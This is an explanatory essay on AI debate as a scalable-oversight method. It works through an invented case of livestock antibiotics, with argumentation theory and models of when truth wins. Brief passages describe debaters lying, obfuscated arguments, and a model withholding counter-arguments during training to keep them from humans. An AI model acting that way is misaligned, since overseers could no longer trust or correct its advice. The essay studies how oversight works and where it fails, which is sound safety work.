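# Can debate between AI systems reliably expose harmful policy recommendations?

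## How AI debate works and what it means for a recommendation to survive one

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems when their work is too complex for people to check. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and each debater earns a reward for winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the idea. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers. Researchers have tried it mostly on questions with known answers, such as reading comprehension and programming problems. A government that asks an AI system for policy advice has no known answer to check the advice against, and the harm from bad advice may take decades to appear. It is unclear how much such a government learns when a recommendation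 survives a debate.

A reader who doesn't understand the science in a long AI-written report on public policy cannot say which draft is better, let alone whether the report is correct. The AI researcher Julian Michael gives this example in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many small decisions with several defensible options, as well as requirements that nobody wrote down. The agent might compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. The finished paper could look fine even to an expert, and overseers who reward it would be training the agent to do the same again. A second AI system of equal skill could point to the discarded statistics, giving the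 overseer one specific thing to check.

### The procedure

The version that Irving and colleagues describe has five parts.

1. Both AI systems receive the question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The two take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The instruction can be as plain as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
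5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali", which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might feel sure of an answer that the next statement would change. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

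The exchange follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments, so the debaters don't list everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. The case for trusting so short a record is that each debater, playing to win, picks the most damaging reply available, which makes the line they follow evidence about the lines they didn't. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players. The comparison also shows a weakness of the method, since the result of a game between two poor players is little evidence of whether the opening move was good.

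Experimenters usually fix a debate's length in advance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round because earlier work had found that judges can lean towards whoever speaks second. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) assigned different roles, with one AI system proposing an answer and a critic declaring whether it agrees. A ministry would want something similar from a reviewer, but if the critic wrongly agrees, the judge has no objection to consider.

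Debate can be used to train AI systems or to examine a particular recommendation. In training, developers run many debates and adjust the systems according to who wins. They hope the systems learn to argue honestly because honest arguments win, which depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues see no need for a debate after training, when the system simply answers. A ministry would then receive advice that no opponent had examined, and would base its trust on the system's training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such training might establish an upper limit on the share of bad outputs, but that limit would not show whether a particular recommendation is one of them.

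The other use is to vet a single piece of advice by debating it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keep the procedure running after training but without a human judge. Users trust the first system's output unless the second points out a flaw. Elasky and colleagues skip training and have existing models criticise one another's answers. The two uses are connected because vetting needs a capable opponent, and debate training is one way to produce one.

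### An invented case: antibiotics for livestock

The following case, including its figures and chemistry, is invented. An AI system advises an agriculture ministry to approve routine low doses of antibiotics for healthy livestock. The doses raise yields at once, but over several decades they also breed bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. The officials who must decide are not microbiologists, so they ask for a debate in which one AI system defends the recommendation and another opposes it.

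The defender argues that low doses of antibiotics raised animals' growth by six percent on forty trial farms, and that permitting them would lower meat prices within a year. The opponent answers that low doses kill the weak bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, so in thirty years patients will die of infections that doctors now cure in a week. The defender replies that the permit covers only veterinary drugs, which no hospital uses, so resistance to them harms no patient. The opponent says that one drug on the list is a close chemical relative of a hospital drug, that bacteria resistant to the first also resist the second, and that the ministry's own laboratory has the cultures to confirm this. The officials call the laboratory, which confirms it, and they refuse the permit.

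Without that last turn, the same officials would have approved the recommendation. They would have heard a serious objection and a sensible answer to it, and the record would have looked like a thorough review.

### Four conditions for a rejection

For the officials to reject the harmful permit, a decisive counter-argument had to exist, the opponent had to find it and have enough room in the debate to present it, and the judge had to accept it.

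A decisive counter-argument is a true objection that would lead a judge who fully understood it to reject the recommendation. A harmful policy may not have one. If nobody had ever grown the two kinds of bacteria side by side, the danger would be the same, but no argument available today might be enough to convince a careful official. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over heads or tails if the coin stays covered. The guarantees that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove are similarly limited to cases where very extensive human analysis could, in principle, have checked the reasoning.

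Whether the opponent finds the objection depends on how strong the opponent is. Irving and colleagues want debaters of roughly equal ability, because a much stronger defender may be able to lie in ways that the opponent cannot refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model. The copies would be equally able, but they could share a blind spot. An argument can also contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Buhl and colleagues add that a model might withhold certain good counter-arguments during training to keep them from humans. A reader of the transcript could not tell whether a missing objection had been withheld or had never occurred to either side.

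A debate may also be too short to explain some harms. Carro and colleagues' limits allow each debater 300 words in total. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate as a training method (RLAIF is training on feedback from another AI system), the instructions capped a response at 150 words. The chemical relative can be explained in two sentences, but a harm that builds up over thirty years through trade, farm practice and hospital prescribing may not fit within these limits. As a partial remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits that the exchange cannot settle the question and shows why. The opponent could then win by proving that the debate is too short to rule out the harm, without having to prove the harm itself. They also warn that debate becomes useless if a plea of ignorance always wins.

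Finally, the judge may hear the objection and do nothing with it. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic problems with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge treated the critic's statement as a claim to verify. Where debate did not help, judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as one party's testimony. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small number, but officials make the same familiar mistake when they write "the opponent raised concerns about resistance" and then sign the permit without checking those concerns.

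All of these conditions must hold, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose every harmful recommendation has a decisive counter-argument. If the opponent finds nine in ten of these, can show nine in ten of the ones it finds within the limit, and the judge accepts nine in ten of those shown, the ministry rejects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of harmful recommendations. It approves the other 27 percent after what appears to be a proper debate. Nobody has measured these rates for policy advice, and the real ones could be better or much worse.

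An endorsement means that the defending side won. The recommendation may be harmless, or it may be harmful and a step in the chain may have failed. A transcript of a few hundred words can show that no objection succeeded, but it can't show that no decisive objection exists, because it doesn't contain every argument that anyone could have made.

### What "unrefuted" means

The gap between those two statements can be defined exactly using a theory that predates AI debate by more than twenty years. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of the attacks between them, which can be drawn as dots and arrows. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if members of that set attack every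 argument that attacks it.

This gives a cautious procedure for deciding what to believe. It first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then accepts every argument whose attackers are each attacked by an argument already accepted, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. Dung calls the resulting set the grounded extension.

In the first three turns of the antibiotics debate, R is the recommendation with its supporting reasons, A is the resistance objection, and B is the reply that the permit covers only veterinary drugs. A attacks R, and B attacks A. In the first pass, only B enters the grounded extension, because nothing attacks it. In the second pass, R enters too, because B attacks R's only attacker, A. A third pass adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {B, R} and the recommendation survives.

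Now let C be the point about the chemical relative, which attacks B. The first pass accepts only C. The second pass also accepts A, because C attacks A's only attacker. No pass accepts R, because nothing in the accepted set attacks A. Each turn of the debate has therefore reversed whether R is accepted.

| Arguments on the record | Accepted in the end | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| R | R | stands |
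| R, A | A | falls |
| R, A, B | B, R | stands |
| R, A, B, C | C, A | falls |

If all four arguments are sound, the bottom row gives the verdict the ministry ought to reach. But the procedure uses only the arguments it is given. If nobody states C, it returns R, with no sign that anything is missing. If the opponent says nothing, it accepts R in a single pass. Dung's theory intentionally allows this acceptance by default, because he set out to capture how people reason with incomplete information, drawing a conclusion when there is no counter-argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on the same default when they trust an output because the opponent has pointed out no flaw.

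The result also depends on which arguments the judge thinks attack which. The calculation above assumes that B attacks A but A does not attack B. A more sceptical judge might think that the two merely contradict each other, so that A attacks B as well. Every argument then has an attacker, so the first pass accepts nothing, the procedure ends with an empty set, and R does not stand. The same three statements therefore lead to approval or no approval, depending on whether the judge takes the defender's reply as a refutation or a disagreement. Dung's theory cannot resolve this, because it takes the attacks as given. In a debate the judge has to supply them, even though the debate is held because the judge could not reliably settle the question alone.

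The ministry would like to know whether R will stand no matter what arguments anyone adds. Mailly and Rossit (2020) define this property in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*. They assume a finite universe of possible arguments and call a framework stable with respect to an argument if that argument keeps its status whichever others from the universe are added. If only R is on the record and A, B and C could still be added, there are eight possible continuations, including the one in which nobody adds anything. R stands in five of them and falls in three, so its status is not stable. Mailly and Rossit show how to check for stability in general, but the check requires the complete universe of arguments, and a ministry that already had that list would have little need for a debate.

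### The ministry's two possible errors

In debate theory, soundness means that a false claim loses when its opponent argues well, which guards against the officials approving a harmful policy. Completeness means that a true claim wins when its defender argues well, which guards against them refusing a good one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a debate procedure by its completeness and soundness. For the claim that the ministry should approve the permit, a procedure has completeness c if the judge approves with probability at least c whenever the claim is true and the defender follows the honest strategy, whatever the opponent does. It has soundness s if the judge approves with probability at most s whenever the claim is false and the opponent follows the honest strategy, whatever the defender does. They require c to be above one half and s to be below it. A smaller s is better, because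 s is the highest chance that a harmful policy is approved when the opponent follows the honest strategy. Human judgement determines what counts as true in this model, so approving a policy would not count as an error if people would fail to recognise its harm even after unlimited analysis.

When the opponent is weak, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. If the opponent never objects to anything, acceptance by default leads the ministry to approve every policy, good or harmful. Reversing the default, so that a policy fails unless its defender can show that no decisive objection exists, would block the harmful policies along with nearly all of the good ones. For training, Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful endorsement the worse error, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. A ministry cannot assume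 the same ranking, because refusing a useful drug also harms farmers and people who buy food.

Soundness also assumes that the opponent plays well, which limits how much repeating the debate can help. If s is 0.1 and the ministry takes the majority verdict of three independent debates, the chance of approving a harmful policy falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. This reduction applies to errors that come from chance, but not to objections the opponent is unable to find. If the opponent cannot find the chemical relative, all three debates will end in endorsement.

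## The case that a harmful recommendation will be refuted

Supporters of debate expect a capable opponent to find the chemical relative, because it is rewarded only if it defeats the permit. This expectation rests on the central claim of Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

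Irving and colleagues tried the idea with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal only one pixel. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The other, who must argue that the picture shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar must explain those pixels too. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. The researchers ran no formal experiment, but they found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

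The hope that training will produce honest debaters is about an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. In that state, a defender that expected the chemical relative to come up would have no reason to recommend the permit.

### Debating an action

Irving and colleagues propose debate for actions as well as questions, and a system that acts step by step, such as a robot, would need one debate for each action. They also consider answers too long for a judge to read, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing. The debaters show the judge small parts of the text, and if one of them has written something that "would have bad consequences", the other can warn the judge while most of the text stays hidden. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving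 gives the example of a 300-page book with one malicious argument in the middle. The opponent only has to point to that passage, and could do the same with a harmful passage in a long policy report.

The 2018 paper does not discuss policies whose harm arrives decades after approval. Its warning about bad consequences does not distinguish harms next year from harms in thirty years, so the case that debate would expose distant harms has to rest on the general argument. The most closely related material is a method for checking long simulations, which is part of the paper's mathematical case.

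### How a short debate can settle a large question

The mathematical case replaces the human judge with a computer program that never makes a mistake but has limited time. The number of steps it takes can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. This limit is called polynomial time, and the class of questions the program can answer alone within it is called P. If an AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the program can also handle the class called NP, where answers are hard to find but quick to check, as with a sudoku.

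An opponent extends the judge's reach further. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge sides with the defender after reading the question q, the defender's statement x and the opponent's reply y. The defender can be sure of winning exactly when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a standard theorem gives every PSPACE problem a formula of this shape. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

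Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false, such as 11 primes between 51 and 100, when there are 10. The opponent picks that half, and the debater must split it again. After six halvings the debater may be defending the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 7 × 13 = 91. With a billion numbers, the game would take about thirty halvings.

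The judge in this example never looks at most of the numbers. Checking one path through the tree of possible disputes is enough here, because an opponent who knows every correct count will always choose a branch that contains a lie.

The same procedure can check a simulation, which is closer to the ministry's problem. Suppose the ministry has a model that calculates next month's share of resistant bacteria from this month's. The defender states the model's results after fifteen and thirty years, and the opponent says which half contains a false figure. After at most nine halvings, they disagree about a single month, which the judge can calculate. A one-year forecast would take at most four halvings, so for a process like this, a false forecast about harm thirty years away is only slightly harder to refute than one about harm a year away.

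This works only if the model has no randomness. Suppose instead that resistance has a 5 percent chance of taking hold in any month. The defender could report that it failed to take hold in each of the 360 months. Each monthly report would be plausible, so the opponent couldn't show that any one of them was false, but the chance of the whole history is about one in 100 million. Irving and colleagues suggest that the opponent could sometimes find a measurement that shows the luck is too consistent, but they doubt that one always exists. The opponent could also present an equally plausible history in which resistance spreads, but a dishonest opponent could do the same against a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues left the design of a suitable debate as an open problem, and later work on debate rules has returned to it.

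The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best available move, and a judge who has limited time but is never wrong. In the livestock case, such a debater would already know how every drug on the list relates to every hospital drug. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

### The digit experiment

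In 2018 AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from either four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The debaters were search programs that explored 10,000 continuations of the game before each move, using the judge to score them. For each image, the researchers ran one game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of those games.

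| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four, even though one debater chose half of the pixels to mislead the judge. Much of the gain came from making the liar name its digit first. Without that rule, the liar could change its answer during the game and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. A ministry could apply the same rule by requiring the debater defending a policy to state at the start which harms it denies and over what period.

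The experiment supports the idea that competing debaters can pick out informative evidence for a weak judge. It provides little evidence about policy, because a debater could not lie about the colour of a pixel and the correct digit was known. In a policy debate, a debater can't show the judge today how resistance will spread over thirty years.

The liar succeeded mostly by passing off other digits as 8s or 9s, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably responsible. Debaters could reveal only white pixels, which belong to the written digit, but the best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a black pixel where an 8 would be white. The honest debater could see that proof but was not allowed to show it. An opponent of the livestock permit would be in a similar position if the ministry accepted only completed studies as evidence and the decisive fact was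 that nobody had tested the two drugs together.

### What must be true of arguments for honesty to win

Real officials make mistakes, unlike the judge in the theorem. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski asks what would let honest debaters win in front of a judge who can be fooled. He imagines a judge choosing a delivery route who, without checking the distance, approves any route the AI system calls "peaceful" or "democratic". Demski assumes that such a judge will correct the mistake once somebody explains it well enough.

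He calls an explanation that defeats a proposal or an argument a defeater. His case rests on three assumptions:

1. Every sufficiently bad option has a defeater, so there is always some way to explain to the judge why it is bad.
2. Every bad argument has a defeater. This includes bad defeaters, and it applies at every level of the debate.
3. An honest argument has no honest defeater. Demski added this in the discussion below the essay and said that he should have stated it explicitly.

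For the livestock permit, the first assumption means that some explanation would show the officials that the permit is dangerous. The second means that the defender's false reassurance about veterinary drugs can be answered, in this case by pointing to the chemical relative. The third means that if the permit were harmless, no honest objection could defeat the honest case for it.

The first assumption comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). A hellworld is a world that is very bad by our own values, even if it looks attractive. Armstrong accepts that a powerful AI system could build one whose bad parts are too complex to describe to us. He argues that a trustworthy AI system could still summarise the problem by naming the value that the world violates and explaining how that value follows from ours. Human values come from humans, so he doubts that something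 could violate them in a way that nobody could summarise to us. However, he is very sceptical that anyone will obtain such a trustworthy system.

Armstrong's argument covers only part of what the ministry needs. His AI system already has information about the bad world and has to explain what is wrong with it. The officials would agree that untreatable infections are bad, but they dispute whether the permit will cause them. The evidence to settle that may be missing, as with the covered coin. Demski's example is what Plato ate two days before he met Socrates, which no argument can now establish. If the defender replies that new drugs will have replaced the old ones by then, the reply may be false even though no one can show it today.

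A commenter on the essay points out another gap. Even if a flaw has a simple description, the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. For example, an official may understand the statement "these two drugs are close relatives" but not be able to tell whether it is true of the drugs on the list.

### Rewarding an honest concession

Demski makes assumptions about which arguments exist, and he intends his scoring system to reward honest ones. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive defeater and loses two if its opponent then defeats that argument. A debater that concedes loses no further points. Suppose the debate ends after any given turn with probability p, and the opponent defeats every false argument if it gets the chance. A debater that uses a false defeater gains 1 and then loses 2 with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1.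 If p is 0.1, it loses 0.8 points on average and would do better to concede. If the penalty were only one point, it would gain 0.1 on average, because the debate might end before the opponent could answer.

The heavier penalty can also discourage an honest opponent from objecting. Rohin Shah, who debated the proposal with Demski, pointed out that the first debater could recommend something harmful and count on the second to keep quiet. An opponent that knows about the chemical relative gains a point by mentioning it but then loses two if the defender finds a convincing false reply, so mentioning it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a reply is below one half. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to the usual zero-sum rule.

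Shah's other objection applies to any scoring rule. If every argument has a convincing reply, whether true or false, nothing in the game distinguishes an honest debater from a dishonest one. Debate therefore works only if at least some honest arguments have no convincing reply, true or false, which is a stronger condition than Demski's third assumption. Demski suspects that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to anything. He hopes that false replies will be harder to find than true ones during training, but he thinks it would be hard to become confident of this.

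### From a hidden cost to a refusal

Another commenter on Demski's essay applies the supporters' argument about remote harm to the question "Should we enact policy X?" If the policy would eventually violate the judge's values in an unacceptable way, the opponent can say so, which is a very strong argument if the opponent can back it up. Debate will therefore recommend the policy only if no such argument is available. Some steps in this reasoning are better supported than others.

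| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If the permit has an unacceptable long-run cost, there is a true objection that the officials could understand. | Assumption |
| The opponent gains by raising it, and one such objection is enough. | Follows from the rules, if the judge applies them |
| The opponent finds it. | Part of the definition of optimal play; an assumption about real systems |
| The opponent can narrow the dispute over any false reply to a point that the officials can check. | Theorem for PSPACE problems and an error-free judge; an assumption about policy |
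| The officials agree that the cost is unacceptable. | Assumption |

The opponent's incentive is the strongest part of the case. An ordinary reviewer may earn the same fee whether or not they find a problem, but a debater wins only by finding one. In an online discussion of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano said this had been his main argument for debate in 2015. An error deep in a chain of reasoning might never come up in other forms of training, but a strategic debater could steer the discussion towards it.

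The opponent also has the easier task, since it needs to find only one flaw. In competitive debating, teams lose credit for leaving an opponent's points unanswered, but Irving and colleagues want the judge to accept the refutation of a single point as sufficient, even if the other side has made several. They recognise that people may find this unnatural. A judge who has seen one argument refuted may still be swayed by another that was moving.

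A debater may want to find a flaw but be unable to. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagines a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. The opponent could win by pointing to it but may be too weak to find it. He says that the argument for short debates "leans a whole lot on debaters being very strong". A rare side effect of a national policy could be just as hard to find.

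Irving illustrates the narrowing step with an informal debate about quantum computing, held before a judge from outside the field. A debater who falsely claims that quantum computers can solve every problem in NP can be vague at first, but has to invent an algorithm when the honest debater asks for one. The honest debater then works through the algorithm until the error comes down to simple algebra, which the judge can check by hand or with software. The actual debate went less smoothly because the judge misunderstood the question at the start and nobody corrected the mistake, which made Irving's honest side harder to argue.

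Narrowing the livestock debate worked because it ended in a question that the ministry's laboratory could answer. If the last point in dispute had been how hospitals will prescribe drugs in thirty years, nobody could have given the officials the answer. The length of a debate also matters. A commenter on the 2018 paper objected that short debates favour answers with short justifications, and Irving replied that one could equally call this a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of". In the livestock case, this bias could favour approval, because the benefit is quicker to state than the harm.

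The wording of the question can also exclude a long-run objection. The commenter who applied Demski's argument to policy doubted that people would always ask whether to enact a policy, since they might instead ask how much it would improve some measure. If the ministry asks only how much the permit will raise yields, the defender can answer correctly and win. Debate would then expose the harm only if the rules rewarded the opponent for challenging the question.

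### Questions of value

Even if everyone agrees on what the permit will do, the officials still have to decide whether those effects are acceptable. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving says that a good debate about "What should we do?" would have to cover ethics, strategy and the nature of moral claims. He wants debate to approximate what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time and considering every counter-argument. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving also describes the aim as doing what people would want if they understood all the consequences, which would include those that arrive in thirty years.

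He expects debate to help by showing judges errors in their own thinking. In one experiment, researchers sent employers pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names received more calls. A debater could tell the employer to ignore the name and look at the applicant's experience. The experiment also suggests a way to test debate on moral questions without knowing the full answer. Debate fails the test if a debater can use the name to make one of two otherwise identical CVs look worse.

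A similar test for long-run harm would compare two permits that cause the same number of deaths, one after two years and the other after thirty. The results would be harder to interpret because officials may reasonably disagree about whether the date of a death should affect the decision, whereas almost everyone agrees that an applicant's name should not. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that success at distinguishing cats from dogs would not show that people can be argued out of mistaken moral views. They proposed choosing a subject on which people are known to be biased and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias.

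Irving raises a further difficulty in the interview, which arises when there is a group of judges. Suppose three officials vote on the permit. The first believes the permit will cause resistance in hospitals and that this would be unacceptable. The second accepts only the prediction, and the third accepts only the value judgement. All three reason consistently, and a majority accepts each part of the case against the permit, yet two of them vote to approve it. Irving thinks the solution will need some mixture of individual reflection and voting, but he doesn't know what mixture.

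He does not expect debate to settle every moral question. If it proves unreliable on what humanity should do over the long-term future, he would set that question aside and let a debater win by admitting ignorance. He would not trust a conclusion that people should permanently fix their present values, even if it came from long reflection. This caution depends on what he calls "a very strong assumption about the world", that it is safe to make such decisions slowly. By contrast, he says, the driver of a car with no brakes that is heading for an obstacle has to turn left or right at once. The livestock ministry can follow his advice only if it is safe to leave the permit unsigned.

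## The case that some real dangers will go unshown

Critics can accept most of the supporters' case and still distrust a permit that has survived a debate. Although the opponent may want to win and one true objection may be enough, a harmful recommendation survives if any of the four conditions for rejecting it is not met. Some critics also doubt that very capable debaters would follow the rules. The limit on length has the most exact theory behind it.

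### A debate that ends one fact short

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate to find out when the winning answer is true. For example, they suggest that "a compelling lie" might win a debate about which of two immigration policies does more good. The simplest version of their model is called feature debate.

- A world w is a list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge knows only the prior, which gives the probability of each possible world.
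- The question asks for a number f(w) between 0 and 1. If the question is whether the permit will cause serious harm, 1 means yes and 0 means no.
- The debaters choose their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them.
- The judge works out f̂, the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probability.
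- The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ wins. The first debater's score is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second debater's score is the negative of that.

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. They also assume that the judge never miscalculates, so any remaining error comes from what the debaters leave out.

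A debate is ε-truth promoting if, under optimal play, the winning answer is within ε of the truth in every possible world. A weaker property, being ε-truth promoting in expectation, requires only that the average error be at most ε.

The rules reward a debater for predicting what the judge will believe at the end, which may differ from the truth. Kovařík and Carey prove that the two match when the debate is long enough for either debater to reveal, without help, every feature the answer depends on. The guarantee fails if the debate is any shorter.

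Suppose the livestock permit causes serious harm only if one of the farm drugs is a close relative of a hospital drug, the resistant bacteria can pass from animals to people, and hospitals have no other drug that works. The officials think each of these conditions has a one in ten chance of being true, independently of the others. In fact all three are true, but each debater may reveal only two facts.

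| Facts revealed by the opponent | Officials' belief that the permit is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The drugs are related | 1% |
| The bacteria also pass to people | 10% |
| Hospitals also have no other drug | 100% |

The opponent has to stop at the third row. The defender knows the remaining fact but spends its two turns on irrelevant growth figures from the trial farms. The officials finish with a belief of 10 percent. An opponent that gave the true answer, 1, would score −0.9 and lose to a defender that answered 0.1 and scored 0.9. The winning answer is wrong by 0.9, and one more turn each would have reduced the error to zero.

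The average error barely reflects this. In 999 worlds out of 1,000, at least one of the three facts is false, and the defender wins correctly by revealing it. The average error is therefore 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. A ministry that kept a record of such debates would see nearly perfect accuracy, even though every harmful permit in the record had survived.

### Which harms fit into a short debate

How much a short debate can reveal depends on how the facts combine. The invented cases below follow the rules of feature debate, with two facts for each debater.

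| How the harm arises | What the officials believe at the end |
|---|---|
| Any one of several facts is enough to cause it | The truth, once the opponent reveals one such fact |
| One fact accounts for half of the harm, another for a quarter, another for an eighth, and so on | Within 0.125 of the truth |
| It is spread equally over 100 districts, of which 70 suffer | 0.5, when the truth is 0.7 |
| It requires three facts together, each with a one in ten chance | 0.1, when the truth is 1 |

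Debate does well in the top two rows. When a single fact is enough to show harm, the defender cannot offset it by revealing other facts. When the facts decline steeply in importance, each debater uses its turns on the most important facts that favour its side, and every extra turn halves the largest possible error.

The case of the 100 districts is less obvious. The officials begin by thinking that each district is as likely to suffer as not. When the opponent reveals two that will suffer and the defender reveals two that won't, the officials' estimate of the share that will suffer stays at 0.5. It stays there until each debater has revealed 30 districts and the defender has run out of unharmed ones, and it reaches 0.7 only when the opponent has revealed all 70 that will suffer. In a real debate, the two sides would trade examples and the officials would conclude that the evidence is mixed.

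Long-run harms probably tend to resemble the bottom two rows. A harm next month often has one identifiable cause, but a harm in thirty years may depend on a chain of unlikely events or build up from small losses in many places. If so, a word limit makes distant harms harder to show than near ones, even for an opponent that knows everything.

Supporters can answer that real debaters do more than reveal isolated facts. The opponent could claim that all three conditions hold and challenge the defender to say which one is false. The defender would have to pick one, perhaps the lack of other hospital drugs, and the officials would need to check only that one. Irving and colleagues used the same narrowing to settle a claim about many primes with one multiplication. Here it requires one check, while feature debate requires three revealed facts.

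The officials could also draw a conclusion from the defender's silence. If hospitals did have another drug, the defender could have ended the argument by naming it, so why did it talk about growth figures? Kovařík and Carey's judge never asks this, because it updates only on the facts that the debaters reveal. How much the silence tells the officials depends on how likely the defender was to know of another drug if one existed. Call that probability k. After the defender's silence, the chance that no other drug exists is

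0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − k))

If k is 1 and the debaters are silent, there is certainly no other drug. If k is 0.9, the chance that there is no other drug is 53 percent, and if k is 0.5, it is only 18 percent. The supporters' answer on length is therefore good when debaters know the relevant facts, but much weaker when they may be as ignorant as the officials.

### A fact that nobody has

The debaters in the basic model have complete information about the world. Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect information as an extension, and on policy questions that would be the normal case. Suppose neither debater knows whether hospitals will have another drug in thirty years. The officials will end at 10 percent whether or not the permit will be harmful, and a longer debate won't change that.

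The supporters' best reply is that the opponent can object without the missing fact. A one in ten chance of untreatable infections could be reason enough to refuse a permit whose benefit is slightly cheaper meat. The objection is then about a present risk, which the officials can weigh without knowing what will happen.

This reply helps only as far as the probability can be trusted. If the officials had started with a 1 percent chance that there would be no other drugs, the same debate would have left them at 1 percent, and they might reasonably have signed. The debaters can argue about which starting figure is right, but no laboratory can settle a disagreement over how quickly researchers will invent drugs.

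### Two copies with one blind spot

Irving and colleagues suggested using two copies of the same model so that neither debater could overpower the other. Irving gives another reason in comments on an online forum. He thinks a defender should be unable to hide anything from a similar opponent that can read either the defender's reasoning or the material the defender is working from. He expects this to fail when the defender is very different from the opponent or stronger than it. He writes that debate needs some guarantee that the opponent "knows what A knows", where A is the defender.

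That guarantee protects the ministry when the defender conceals a danger it knows about, but not when the defender has overlooked the danger. Two copies of a model have the same internal settings and learned from the same text and feedback. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read during the debate, and the randomness in how each chooses its words. If the training text barely mentions that the two drugs are related, or often treats veterinary drugs as harmless to people, both copies will tend to make the same mistake.

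Suppose, using invented figures, that one copy finds 80 percent of the dangers in a policy. If its misses were pure chance, a second copy would find 80 percent of the dangers the first had missed. But suppose that all copies share a blind spot that hides 15 percent of the dangers. One copy could still find 80 percent overall by finding about 94 percent of the rest, but ten copies working separately would find only 85 percent.

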